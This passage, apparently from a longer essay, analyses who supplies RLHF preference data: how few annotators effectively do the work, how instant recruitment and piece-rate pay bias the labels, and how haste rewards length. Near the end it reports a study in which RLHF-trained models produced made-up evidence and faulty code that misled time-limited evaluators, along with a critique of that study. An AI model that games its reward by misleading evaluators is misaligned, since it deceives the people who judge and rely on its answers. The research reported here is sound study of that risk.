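5 × 0.10² + 51 × 0.0098² = 0.0500 + 0.0049 = 0.0549

Although 56 people took part, the effective number of participants is about 18. The same method gives about 77 for Anthropic's red-teamers if 50 people shared 80% of the attempts and 250 shared the rest.

Given the shares that the developers reported, these results are upper limits, because the effective number is highest when everyone in a group does the same amount of work. The 20 Anthropic workers almost certainly did unequal amounts. If five of them did half of the group's work, the effective number would fall from 31 to about 23.

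| Project | Material collected | Annotators | Reported concentration | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 2021 | 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations | 56 | 5 people did about 50% | At most about 18 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 training prompts | About 40 | – | At most about 40 |
| LaMDA safety labels, 2022 | Labels for about 48,000 responses | 116 | – | At most 116 |
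| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | – | About 20 people did about 80% of the early data | At most about 31 for the early data |
| Anthropic red teaming, 2022 | 38,961 attempts | 324 | About 50 people did about 80% | At most about 77 |

A dash marks a missing figure.

### Why the number matters for claims about groups

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the public would prefer a chatbot to decline to give political opinions, and each annotator has a settled view that they apply every time the question comes up. The estimate from the dataset is then an average of the annotators' views, weighted by each person's share of the work. If the annotators were a random sample of the public, the variance of this average (a measure of how much it would differ from one sample to another) would be σ² / N_eff regardless of the number of comparisons, where σ² is the variance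 of views in the population.

If the public is evenly divided, an effective number of 31 gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and an effective number of 18 gives about 23 points. Treating 162,000 comparisons as independent votes would give a margin of about a quarter of a point.

Annotators' choices also depend on the prompt and the two responses, and this makes the problem less severe. Let ρ be the fraction of the variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people, let n be the number of comparisons, and treat the rest of the variation as independent from one comparison to the next. The variance of the average becomes

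σ² × (ρ / N_eff + (1 − ρ) / n)

Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the second term. If lasting differences account for a tenth of the variation, 100,000 comparisons from a pool with an effective number of 31 estimate the public's average view about as precisely as one comparison each from 310 different people. To learn more about the public, the developer would have to recruit more people or divide the work more evenly.

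When everyone agrees, ρ is close to zero and a few careful annotators are enough. For example, nearly everyone prefers a correct sum to an incorrect one, so it matters little who checks the arithmetic. The number of annotators matters most for questions of tone, politics, religion and offence.

Relying on a few people for most of the labels affects small groups most. If a minority makes up 5% of the public, a random sample of 31 people has about a one in five chance of including none of its members. With 18 people, the chance is about two in five. Even if the sample includes one or two members, developers cannot tell from the data whether those people's preferences are personal or shared by the group. Developers also did not choose their annotators at random, and the margins above do not account for any bias in recruitment.

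Demographic surveys cannot show who made most of the choices, because they count each respondent once, however many choices that person made. Of Anthropic's 324 red-teamers, 115 answered questions about their background. One of them identified as Hispanic, and none gave an age under 25. The 209 who did not answer could include all 50 of the most prolific workers. Ganguli and colleagues collected the answers anonymously, so they could not test whether a worker's background affected the type or success of the attacks. In the InstructGPT survey, women made up 44% of those who gave their gender, but they could have made a much larger or smaller share of the judgements.

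Some evidence suggests that relying on so few labelers did limited harm to these projects' aims. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, so the preference for InstructGPT did not merely reflect the quirks of the original 40 people. But the new group came from the same vendors, and the gap between the two models was wide, so the test was unlikely to reveal differences between the groups on contested questions. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of cases where people disagree about what a model should do.

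Ganguli and colleagues repeated their analysis while adjusting for the most prolific workers and for those who were unusually good or bad at attacking models. Their main conclusions about which models were harder to attack did not change significantly. This supports their comparison of models, but it does not show that the workers' idea of harm matches that of Americans in general, which their survey could not have shown either.

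### What developers disclosed after 2022

Nobody outside the companies can repeat these calculations for current models. Chalkidis searched the public documents for six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators, how much preference data there was, and whether the developer had published the data. The audit covers models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

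InstructGPT is the last GPT model for which OpenAI gave details about the annotators, whom it thanked by name in 2022. In its GPT-4 documents, OpenAI briefly described the same method of collecting comparisons and mentioned gathering more of them, but gave no further information about who made them.

Anthropic followed a similar course. It published about 160,000 comparisons from its early work and described how it had found the workers. For Claude 3 in 2024, it wrote that several "data work platforms" engaged and managed the people who chose preferred responses, and it used similar wording for Claude 4 in 2025. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity in "certain" data projects for the first Gemini, but Chalkidis could not tell whether these included collecting preferences.

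Across the six families, Chalkidis found that developers were mostly open about the format in which they collected preferences, but disclosed much less about how they chose and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the results. As each family matured, its documents gave more space to benchmark scores, safety testing and new abilities. Chalkidis suggests commercial secrecy, a low regard for open science and a neglect of accountability as possible reasons for the omissions.

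Chalkidis made at least one mistake about InstructGPT besides the one about residence. In the audit, Chalkidis questions how OpenAI could have collected preferences from its customers without training them, but the customers supplied prompts and contractors ranked the responses. Both errors concern details that OpenAI published. They do little to weaken the finding that later documents omit such details, which anyone can check by reading those documents.

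Anthropic's September 2026 system card and the companies' training summaries for the EU do not show how concentrated labelling is now. Concentration could have risen or fallen since 2022. Vendors with thousands of workers can spread ordinary comparisons among many of them, while comparisons in a specialised subject may depend on a handful of experts.

Academic reporting on annotators, by contrast, has improved but remains uneven, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. Papers often stated how researchers had recruited annotators, their expertise and how much they had labelled, but often left out their training, language proficiency, pay and demographic background. These omissions were especially common when people evaluated a model's output, a task close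 to preference comparison.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract these details and checked it against 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the model scored 0.61 against the final human codes, and two human coders scored 0.59 against each other. Both scores are moderate, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the entry for any single paper. The researchers selected papers by searching for words related to annotation, so the results do not represent the whole field.

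Even if developers reported the usual details more fully, readers still could not tell how unevenly the work was divided. For WebGPT, 56 contractors completed about 27,800 tasks, an average of about 500 each, but the top five averaged about 2,800. Developers could report the effective number of contractors alongside the headcount without naming any worker or releasing any of the data.

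## Instant recruitment and who answers first

A task on an open marketplace or research panel usually has a fixed number of places and closes once they fill. Someone who is asleep, at work or slow to decide misses it. Who responds first therefore partly determines whose preferences a developer records. Since about 2010, researchers and companies have worked to get responses faster.

### Paying people to wait

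The quickest early systems took about a minute to get one answer from an MTurk worker. They kept workers busy with old tasks until a new one arrived, and reposted the work so it stayed near the top of the list of newest tasks. Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues cut the wait to a few seconds by paying workers to be on call (*Crowds in Two Seconds*, 2011).

A worker accepted the task in advance, read the instructions and left the browser tab open while doing other work. Waiting usually paid between half a cent and one cent a minute. When a request came in, a box popped up on screen and a chime sounded.

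To test the method, the researchers asked workers to click on every verb in a paragraph after a wait of unpredictable length. They collected 1,545 responses from 280 workers. When the wait could last up to one minute, the median response time was 1.8 seconds and 87% of the workers went on to do the task. When it could last up to half an hour, the median rose to 10.3 seconds and only 49% did the task.

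In a second experiment, with waits of up to ten minutes, some workers could earn three cents extra by responding within two seconds, and 61% of them did, compared with 25% of those who got only the alert. The bonus group completed 734 tasks and the alert group 325, so if a developer had combined their work, the bonus group would have supplied 69% of it.

A|B, one of the systems Bernstein and colleagues built on this method, collected something very close to a preference comparison. A user could, for example, photograph two sweaters, ask which looked better, and see five votes within five to seven seconds. In tests the researchers kept eight workers on call, so the five fastest could settle a question before the other three had answered.

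Another of their systems, a camera called Adrenaline, asked workers to find the best frame in a ten-second video. As soon as a third of them had stayed in the same quarter of the video for two seconds, the program cut the rest of the video and everyone continued within that quarter. This took a median of 11.6 seconds, and the people who had shot the videos gave the chosen frames an average of 5.8 out of 9. A slower method, in which some workers picked frames separately and others voted on them, took 41.9 seconds and scored 6.6. The ratings varied too much to prove that the slower method was better, but Bernstein and colleagues recognized that if the first workers to respond were bad at the task, the program could settle on the wrong part of the video and force better workers to choose within it.

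The Adrenaline test also showed how much a fast pool relies on returning workers. Someone joined the on-call pool about every 6 seconds, but a new person joined only about every 49 seconds.

### Keeping the pool fast

A buyer who pays people to wait has to decide how many to keep on call. Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, answered this with a formula that telephone engineers use to predict how often all the lines will be busy. Let ρ be the rate at which tasks arrive divided by the rate at which the buyer can recruit a replacement. If the buyer aims to keep c people on call, the probability that a new task finds nobody there is

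P(empty) = (ρ^c / c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρ^c/c!)

Suppose tasks arrive half as fast as replacements, so ρ is 0.5. With two people on call, 7.7% of tasks arrive when the pool is empty, and with three, 1.3% do. If each person is paid half a cent a minute to wait, the pool of three costs about 75 cents an hour, because an average of 2.5 people are waiting.

Between 10% and 20% of the workers on call never responded to the alert. The 2012 paper recommends alerting a second worker if the first doesn't respond quickly, which costs the buyer little but gives the job to whoever responds faster. It also proposes notifying workers who subscribe to a type of task, and calling workers back shortly before a task is expected. Workers who were called back early began half a second after the task appeared.

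*CLAMShell* (2015) applied the on-call pool to labelling training data for machine learning. The system gave slow tasks to additional workers so that one person could not hold up a batch, and it gradually replaced slow members of the pool with faster ones. People may be slow because they have a poor internet connection, work in a second language or read carefully. The system replaces them whatever the reason, so over time it can remove careful people along with inattentive ones.

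Paying workers to wait on call around the clock is expensive for a small service. *Chorus*, a chat assistant with crowdworkers behind it, required people on call to respond within 20 seconds. According to *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017), which describes its public launch, recruiting through MTurk without a pool of workers on call could occasionally take 20 to 30 minutes. *A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study* found that small services with a permanent pool spend most of their money on waiting time, and combined a pool with ordinary task postings to reduce the cost. A service can also avoid this cost if enough people are willing to wait unpaid.

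### Instant sourcing today

Prolific now sells preference data for RLHF with the slogan "Instantly source diverse evaluators" and promises it "in hours, not weeks". It says the research institute Ai2 cut its own data collection time from weeks to hours. These are marketing claims, but they are plausible because Prolific registers participants and records their traits before a buyer arrives.

The same idea has spread to skilled work. Michael Bernstein, who led the on-call experiments, and the management scholar Melissa Valentine now promote "flash teams" of experts. In *Leading the Future of Work*, they describe recruiting the right people "within minutes" from around the world.

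For *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), an article in The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data. One of them, an unemployed writer whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a Mercor project that stopped two days after she started and never resumed. Several days later, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered her another job, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake, judging conversations between chatbots and what appeared to be real users on points such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

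On that project, managers announced new tasks in a chat channel half an hour ahead. The workers dropped what they were doing and worked as fast as they could while a bar on the screen showed the tasks running out. A screenwriter on another project heard for five weeks that work was about to start. The MTurk workers of 2011 earned half a cent a minute while they waited, but Dzieza mentions no such payment at Mercor.

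Thirty interviews cannot show how common this is among vendors, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The interviews do show how availability can select people even after a vendor has checked their qualifications. A lawyer with a full practice and one who has just lost a job may both pass the screening, but the second is much more likely to be free for a call in 45 minutes. The time of day also affects who can respond. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce on expert platforms includes people with full-time jobs who do this work in their off-hours, as well as professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates. A batch released at 11am mostly excludes those with day jobs, who could take one released at 7pm.

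### Who is there when a task appears

Casey, Chandler and colleagues (2017), in *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers*, found that workers' demographic traits hardly varied with the day of the week, but varied a little with the time of day and with whether people took part early or late in the data collection. Even these small differences meant that researchers could not assume two studies on the platform had drawn the same kind of sample.

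Another team opened 84 sessions at set intervals across two periods of about a week each, and closed each session after 30 people had joined or an hour had passed. The 2,336 MTurk workers who took part answered questions about their personality and made choices about cooperating, punishing unfairness and waiting for a larger reward, with real money at stake. People who took part at night or on weekends had less experience with online studies. The weekend group also scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, and the night group described themselves as less conscientious and more neurotic. Yet the researchers found no difference in the choices by hour or day.

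That result is somewhat reassuring for developers, since it shows that a pool's make-up can shift without changing what people choose. It may not apply to preference comparisons, because nobody in the experiment judged a chatbot's answers. The order in which people took part mattered more than the time of day. Early participants were more experienced, reflective and agreeable than later ones, but less charitable.

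A larger shift took place on Prolific in July 2021, when a teenager named Sarah Frank posted a TikTok video recommending the site as a way to earn money. The video had over four million views within a month. In Prolific's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Charalambides (2021) reports about 30,000 new participants, most of them women in their twenties. Before the video, women had supplied about half of all responses. According to Futurism, a co-founder of Prolific said their share rose as high as 75% for a few days and had fallen to about 60% a few weeks later.

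Some studies were far more lopsided. One researcher who asked for 300 people with no unusual restrictions got 91% women. A member of the Stanford Behavioral Lab wrote on Prolific's forum that the American pool had grown from 40,000 to 80,000, and that perhaps 85% of the participants in many of the lab's studies were now women.

The growth of the pool alone cannot explain such samples. If half of the original 40,000 were women, the enlarged pool would be 75% women even if every newcomer was a woman. For a sample to be 85% women, newcomers would have to be at least 2.3 times as likely as existing members to take a place. The forum figures are rough, but Prolific's lower count of 30,000 newcomers would require an even larger difference. Newcomers had just heard about the site and were probably checking it often.

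About 4,600 studies were affected, roughly a third of those active at the time, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021). Prolific expected that researchers could salvage the great majority. The company had taken steps to protect data quality but otherwise had not balanced samples itself, leaving researchers to choose their participants' traits. Researchers who had applied no filters because earlier samples had come out roughly balanced got whoever responded first. They noticed the imbalance because sex and age are easy to check. A similar influx of people with unusual views about what makes a good answer could have gone unnoticed.

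### How speed becomes bias

A difference in speed distorts the result only if it goes together with a difference in preference. Let R be a person's chance of taking part. Let Y be 1 if the person prefers answer X and 0 otherwise, so that the average of Y is the share of the pool that prefers X. In a large sample, the gap between the share observed and the true share is

bias = Cov(R, Y) / mean(R)

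The covariance, Cov(R, Y), measures how much R and Y rise and fall together. The formula holds because people appear in the sample in proportion to their chance of taking part, so the observed share is the average of R × Y divided by the average of R. The average of R × Y equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, so dividing it by the average of R gives the true share plus the bias.

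Suppose half of a pool is always online and has a 5% chance of taking any given task, while the other half has a 1% chance. Among the always-online half, 60% prefer X, compared with 40% of the others. The true share is 50% and the average chance of taking part is 3%. The average of R × Y is

½ × 0.05 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.017

Subtracting 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 leaves a covariance of 0.002, and dividing by 0.03 gives a bias of 6.7 percentage points, so 56.7% of the sample will prefer X. In a sample of 600, for example, 500 people come from the always-online half, and 300 of them prefer X. The remaining 100 come from the other half, and 40 of them prefer X, for a total of 340 out of 600.

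Collecting more answers in the same way does not remove the bias. With 6,000 answers from separate people, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.3 points, but the interval is centered on 56.7% and excludes the true figure. Raising everyone's chance of taking part by the same factor does not change the bias either, because the factor cancels out. The bias would be zero if the two halves had the same preference, even if they differed in speed.

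The same formula accounts for the surplus of replies from India in the 2015–17 MTurk survey, where willingness to answer varied with country rather than with preference.

Training with a low beta can then enlarge the bias, as it enlarges any majority. A preference that has a majority only among the quickest people could become the model's usual behaviour. If the reward model learns from this sample that 56.7% prefer X, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 writes X about 94% of the time, instead of the 50% that an unbiased sample would have produced.

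### What quotas and slower release repair

After the viral video, Prolific temporarily waived the extra charge for its representative samples, which reserve places by demographic traits. It also credited its fees back to researchers whose participants were less than 25% men, and let buyers exclude people who had joined since the video. Charalambides warned that excluding newcomers could leave researchers with participants who were more practised at taking studies.

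Quotas like these fully remove the bias only when the traits they cover account for the link between speed and preference. If the developer in the example could identify the always-online half and reserve equal places for both halves, the sample would show the true 50%. But a panel records sex and age more readily than how often someone checks for work. Suppose the developer instead reserves equal places for men and women, and that men make up 70% of the always-online half and 30% of the others. Within each sex, the places still go mostly to people who are always online. The sample then shows 56.0% in favour of X, only slightly closer to the true figure than the 56.7% without a quota. Weighting the answers afterwards has the same limit.

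Slower release directly reduces the advantage of people who answer quickly, provided each person can answer only once and places stay open for latecomers. Suppose the 5% and 1% in the example become 25% and 5% for each day an invitation stays open. After one day, the sample's figure is still 56.7%. After ten days, 94% of the always-online half and 40% of the other half have answered, and the figure falls to 54.0%. After thirty days, nearly all of the always-online half and 79% of the other half have answered, and it falls to 51.2%.

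Releasing a batch every few hours is a weaker remedy. It gives people in other time zones and on other shifts a chance, but someone who watches the site all day can still be first to every batch. A limit on answers per person prevents that but requires recruiting many more people.

Keeping an invitation open for thirty days is hard in a typical vendor order, which Lambert describes as six weeks of weekly deliveries. It also cannot reach people who never joined the platform, or who left because they could not work the hours when tasks were available.

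## Pay, speed and divided attention

How annotators are paid affects how long they spend on a task. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) distinguishes three payment methods in online task work. A buyer can pay everyone the same amount per finished task (a piece rate), adjust the amount for the time a task took, or adjust it for the quality of the answer. Piece rates are the most common, partly because most platforms offer them as the default.

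### What a piece rate rewards

Suppose a buyer pays $0.40 for each preference comparison. An annotator who spends three minutes reading both responses completes 20 comparisons an hour and earns $8. One who skims them in a minute completes 60 and earns $24. If the buyer refuses to pay for a share q of the hasty answers but pays for all the careful ones, the hasty annotator earns $24 × (1 − q) an hour, which is less than $8 only when q is more than two thirds.

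Paying more doesn't change this threshold. At $0.80 a comparison, the careful annotator earns $16 an hour and the hasty one $48, so the careful annotator still comes out ahead only if the buyer rejects more than two thirds of the hasty one's answers. This may help explain why earlier studies cited in *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors* (Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues, 2016) found that the level of pay had no effect on data quality.

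Buyers would struggle to reject hasty comparisons at that rate. A choice between two responses usually has no answer key, so a buyer has to check it against someone else's choice, which a person clicking at random will match half the time. If the buyer rejected every mismatch, a random clicker who submitted one choice a minute would still earn $12 an hour. A careful annotator who agreed with the checker 73% of the time, about the rate among InstructGPT's annotators, would earn $5.84 an hour.

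The threat of losing the account is a much stronger deterrent. Suppose losing it would cost an annotator $1,600, which is ten weeks' earnings at 20 hours a week and $8 an hour. Haste brings in an extra $16 an hour, so on average it loses the annotator money once it adds more than a 1% chance per hour of losing the account, or about 1 in 6,000 for each comparison. A buyer can therefore discourage haste by catching very few hasty answers, provided annotators know that haste puts their account at risk and their project isn't about to end.

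In the 2025 survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them at some point, and 86% said the standards for keeping their job were somewhat or very unclear. Workers who are unsure of the standards may slow down or try to guess which response a reviewer would choose.

Fast work isn't always careless. In *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks* (2020), Maddalena, Roitero and Demartini analysed the clicks and keystrokes of crowdworkers judging whether documents were relevant to a search. They found common shortcuts that sped up the work and so raised hourly earnings. A buyer who looks only at completion times cannot tell someone who uses the keyboard efficiently from someone who reads less.

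### Paying for time

OpenAI paid the contractors on WebGPT, its web-searching model, by the hour, so reading for longer did not reduce their pay. At about 10 minutes a comparison, the $0.40 piece rate would have paid them $2.40 an hour. In the full procedure that Nakano and colleagues describe, contractors read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well each claim was supported. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several points and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, OpenAI required every step for only 10% of comparisons and made everything except the verdict optional for the rest.

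Pairs of WebGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. InstructGPT's annotators agreed at almost the same rate, but the tasks were different, so this does not show whether the extra minutes improved the judgements. In OpenAI's own surveys of the WebGPT contractors, the vast majority said they enjoyed the work and were paid fairly, though a significant minority found the work repetitive. The company surveyed only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, which left out those who gave up early.

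Buyers who pay by the hour risk paying for slow work, so many vendors set time targets. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of these felt it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because the target was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping can also leave long or difficult responses to people who are willing to judge them in the time allowed.

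A time target can turn hourly pay into almost a piece rate. One worker at the vendor Telus believed that the company paid for no more than the estimated time, so ten minutes on a task with a five-minute target earned five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, the wage two other Telus workers gave, that task would pay at most $1.17, and someone who always took ten minutes on such tasks would earn $7 an hour.

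A former Outlier worker described a harsher rule on some projects, where a task expired after a maximum time, such as an hour, and the worker received nothing for it. With two minutes left, a worker could submit any answer and be paid for the hour, or check it first and risk losing that pay. The same person also had two-hour tasks to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and earned nothing if every attempt failed. That gives workers a reason to report a doubtful case as a success.

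These are individual accounts from a survey that probably over-represented people with complaints, but they show that hourly pay does not guarantee that a developer's annotators can take the time to read carefully.

### Earnings after unpaid time

Advertised rates overstate what people earn if they also spend unpaid time looking for work. On MTurk, the difference was large. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018) logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers instead of relying on workers' own estimates. They counted time spent searching for tasks and working on tasks that workers abandoned or buyers rejected. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey, which Pawloski cites in *In These Times*, had a less extreme result, but more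 than half of the workers still made less than the minimum wage.

American data workers earned more in 2025. Respondents to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. But 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. For someone working the median hours at the median wage, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce effective pay to $11.76 an hour. The survey also found that 53% were not paid for the time they spent on tests to qualify for work.

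Pay is far lower in Kenya. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers there in December 2025 through a workers' collective's messaging channel. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone earning $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour.

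Most of the Kenyan respondents labelled data, and 33 said they verified user preferences, the listed task closest to preference comparison. Wilson and colleagues review studies describing annotation centres that continuously measure workers' speed, volume and accuracy and press them to meet daily targets.

Unpaid time gives annotators a reason to rush their paid work. In the $0.40 example, an annotator who waits one unpaid hour for every two hours of work would have to finish each comparison in two minutes instead of three to keep earning $8 an hour.

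### Switching between tasks

On an open marketplace, workers also had a reason to look for the next task while doing the current one. Pawloski told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that good work on MTurk "goes really quick", and that workers left their computers on and started at 3am when well-paid jobs appeared. Many used software to help find tasks. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 full-time MTurk workers and concluded that these tools broke up the working day by making it easier to switch between tasks.

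Gould, Cox and Brumby (2013) measured switching directly by programming a web page to record each time a participant left it for another window. Their 22 participants, from a university's online pool, copied values from mock prescriptions into a form. The researchers told them it was essential not to leave the page and threatened to cut the pay of anyone who did, but in the end paid everyone the same. The median participant switched away six times in about half an hour of work. Each absence lasted 16 seconds on average. The page could not record what people did while away.

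The same three researchers then studied MTurk workers in *Diminished control in crowdsourcing* (2016). They report that workers switched to other tasks every five minutes on average, and that there were "indications" that more frequent switching worsened performance. Workers switched less often when the page detected a switch and encouraged them to stay focused.

For *Monotasking or multitasking* (2019), Lascău, Gould and colleagues paid 317 experienced American MTurk workers to complete a questionnaire and recorded when they changed browser tabs. The researchers excluded 14 people whose answers contradicted each other, which may have removed some of the most distracted. Of the other 303, all but 12 left the questionnaire at least once, and the median was five switches. More than three quarters of the absences lasted less than 28 seconds, which is long enough to glance at a list of new tasks,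 but one lasted eleven and a half minutes.

Workers describe themselves as more focused than these logs suggest. In CloudResearch's *How Do Most MTurk Workers Work?*, nearly 80% of workers said they gave one study their full attention without taking breaks or looking for other tasks. Both results could be accurate if people don't count a ten-second glance as an interruption. Even so, a buyer who wants to know about switching should record it instead of asking workers about it.

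Some people switch by choice. About 60% of the workers in the study by Lascău and colleagues leaned towards multitasking on a scale of how much people like working on several things at once. The workers' average score was close to that of students in other studies. People who liked multitasking stayed away slightly longer at each switch, but the correlation was only 0.14, so other things must account for most of the variation. Workers also mentioned children, noise and shared rooms. One kept a fifth of the screen for a program that continually searched for new tasks and sorted them by features such as pay.

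People other than crowdworkers also give research tasks less than their full effort. Necka and colleagues compared 848 MTurk workers with 84 people recruited on a university campus and 98 from the general public in Chicago. Half of the participants estimated how often they themselves did various things that can spoil a study's data. The other half estimated how often the average participant did them, because people may be more honest about others. The three groups reported similar rates overall, even though the campus participants earned about twice as much per hour as the MTurk workers.

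None of these studies measured switching during preference comparisons, and the evidence that switching harms answers is limited. Switching may harm comparisons more than questionnaires, because an annotator has to remember the first response while reading the second.

Forcing people to slow down can also backfire. In data-entry experiments, Gould, Cox and colleagues (*Now Check Your Input*) found that locking the page briefly encouraged people to check what they had typed, but longer locks encouraged them to switch to something else.

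### When less time does no harm

Time limits can improve some kinds of judgement. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of limiting the time crowdworkers had to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. In a later thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena (2017) reports that time limits unexpectedly improved the quality of the results in four experiments. One possible reason is that a limit leaves workers less time for other activities. But a document's subject is often clear from the first few lines, so judging its relevance may not need much reading.

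Extra time can help more on some items than on others, even within one job. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) analysed how long workers took to judge whether a name matched an entry in a database. Workers who took longer gave better judgements on some items and worse ones on others, and on the rest time made no difference. Workers could match "Switzerland" from the web address alone, but "Southern Avenue" was harder. These workers chose their own pace, and confused people may take longer, so the results do not show what would happen if a buyer gave everyone more time.

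*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested a task closer to judging an AI's answer. Judges from MTurk chose an answer to a question about a long passage, and some also saw extracts from the passage and written arguments for the competing answers. Several of these judges complained that the 60-second limit was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers raised it to 90 seconds for half of the questions, and later to 120. Accuracy rose only slightly. The extra time helped most when judges had the passage alone, which suggests that time spent reading arguments is less useful than time spent checking the source.

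Preference comparisons probably differ in the same way. An annotator can see within seconds that one draft of a condolence letter is rude, but may need many minutes to discover that a long answer cites a court case that does not exist.

### How haste rewards length and confidence

Annotators can see that a response is long, has headings or sounds confident before they check any of its claims. If they lack the time to check, or are not paid to, these features will have more influence on which response they choose.

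Haste can have a large effect on a reward model even if it doesn't make annotators like long answers more. Suppose two responses are equally long, but one contains an error. Careful annotators notice the error 90% of the time and hasty ones 30% of the time, and anyone who misses it picks at random. Careful annotators then choose the correct response 95% of the time and hasty ones 65%. Suppose also that when two correct responses differ in length, both groups choose the longer one 70% of the time. The hasty annotators' choices then favor length more strongly than correctness.

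Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences. A response that wins a share P of comparisons against another scores ln(P / (1 − P)) higher.

| Difference between the responses | Lead among careful annotators | Lead among hasty annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One is correct and the other is wrong | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| One is longer | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A reward model trained on the careful choices would reward correctness far more than length, but one trained on the hasty choices would reward length more. Reinforcement learning with the second model would then favour longer answers, which a language model can usually produce more easily than correct ones.

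Existing research supports parts of this account. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In another study it cites, a model trained with a reward model based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer answers of lower quality. The voters were unpaid, so a piece rate cannot be the only cause of such results. The paper also notes that developers often collect crowdsourced ratings from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only about a minute on each.

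### A test with evaluators short of time

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. Their evaluators judged whether a single answer was correct, a simpler task than choosing between two responses. In one experiment, 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, 10 students who could program in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

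RLHF made the answers more convincing but hardly any more accurate. The researchers measured how often evaluators accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training. They used two reward models for the reading task.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
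| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's made-up evidence was more plausible and its answers contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

Lack of effort does not explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They also had a reason to be accurate, since the reading task paid $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Someone who guessed immediately would have averaged $2.25 for a few seconds' work, so the evaluators were evidently not just maximising their pay per minute. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment cannot show how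 many of the errors came from haste.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the training part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages. The language model therefore could not learn to find the right answer, but it could still earn a higher score by arguing persuasively. The code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

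Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the language model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern still did not return. They did not repeat the programming experiments, the experiments with the other reward model or the tests with human evaluators.

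The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, though Chandna and colleagues still consider it plausible. It does not change the finding that evaluators, given three minutes and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, accepted it about two times in three, even though they were experienced readers and earned more for being right. No one has yet tested whether they would have done better with ten minutes.

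## Screening, ratings and written instructions

A buyer usually cannot tell from a single preference comparison whether the annotator was careful, so platforms and developers assess the annotators. They check past records, test annotators before and during the work, compare their answers with other people's, and close accounts. This removes some careless annotators, but also some careful ones whose answers differ from those expected.

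### Approval ratings

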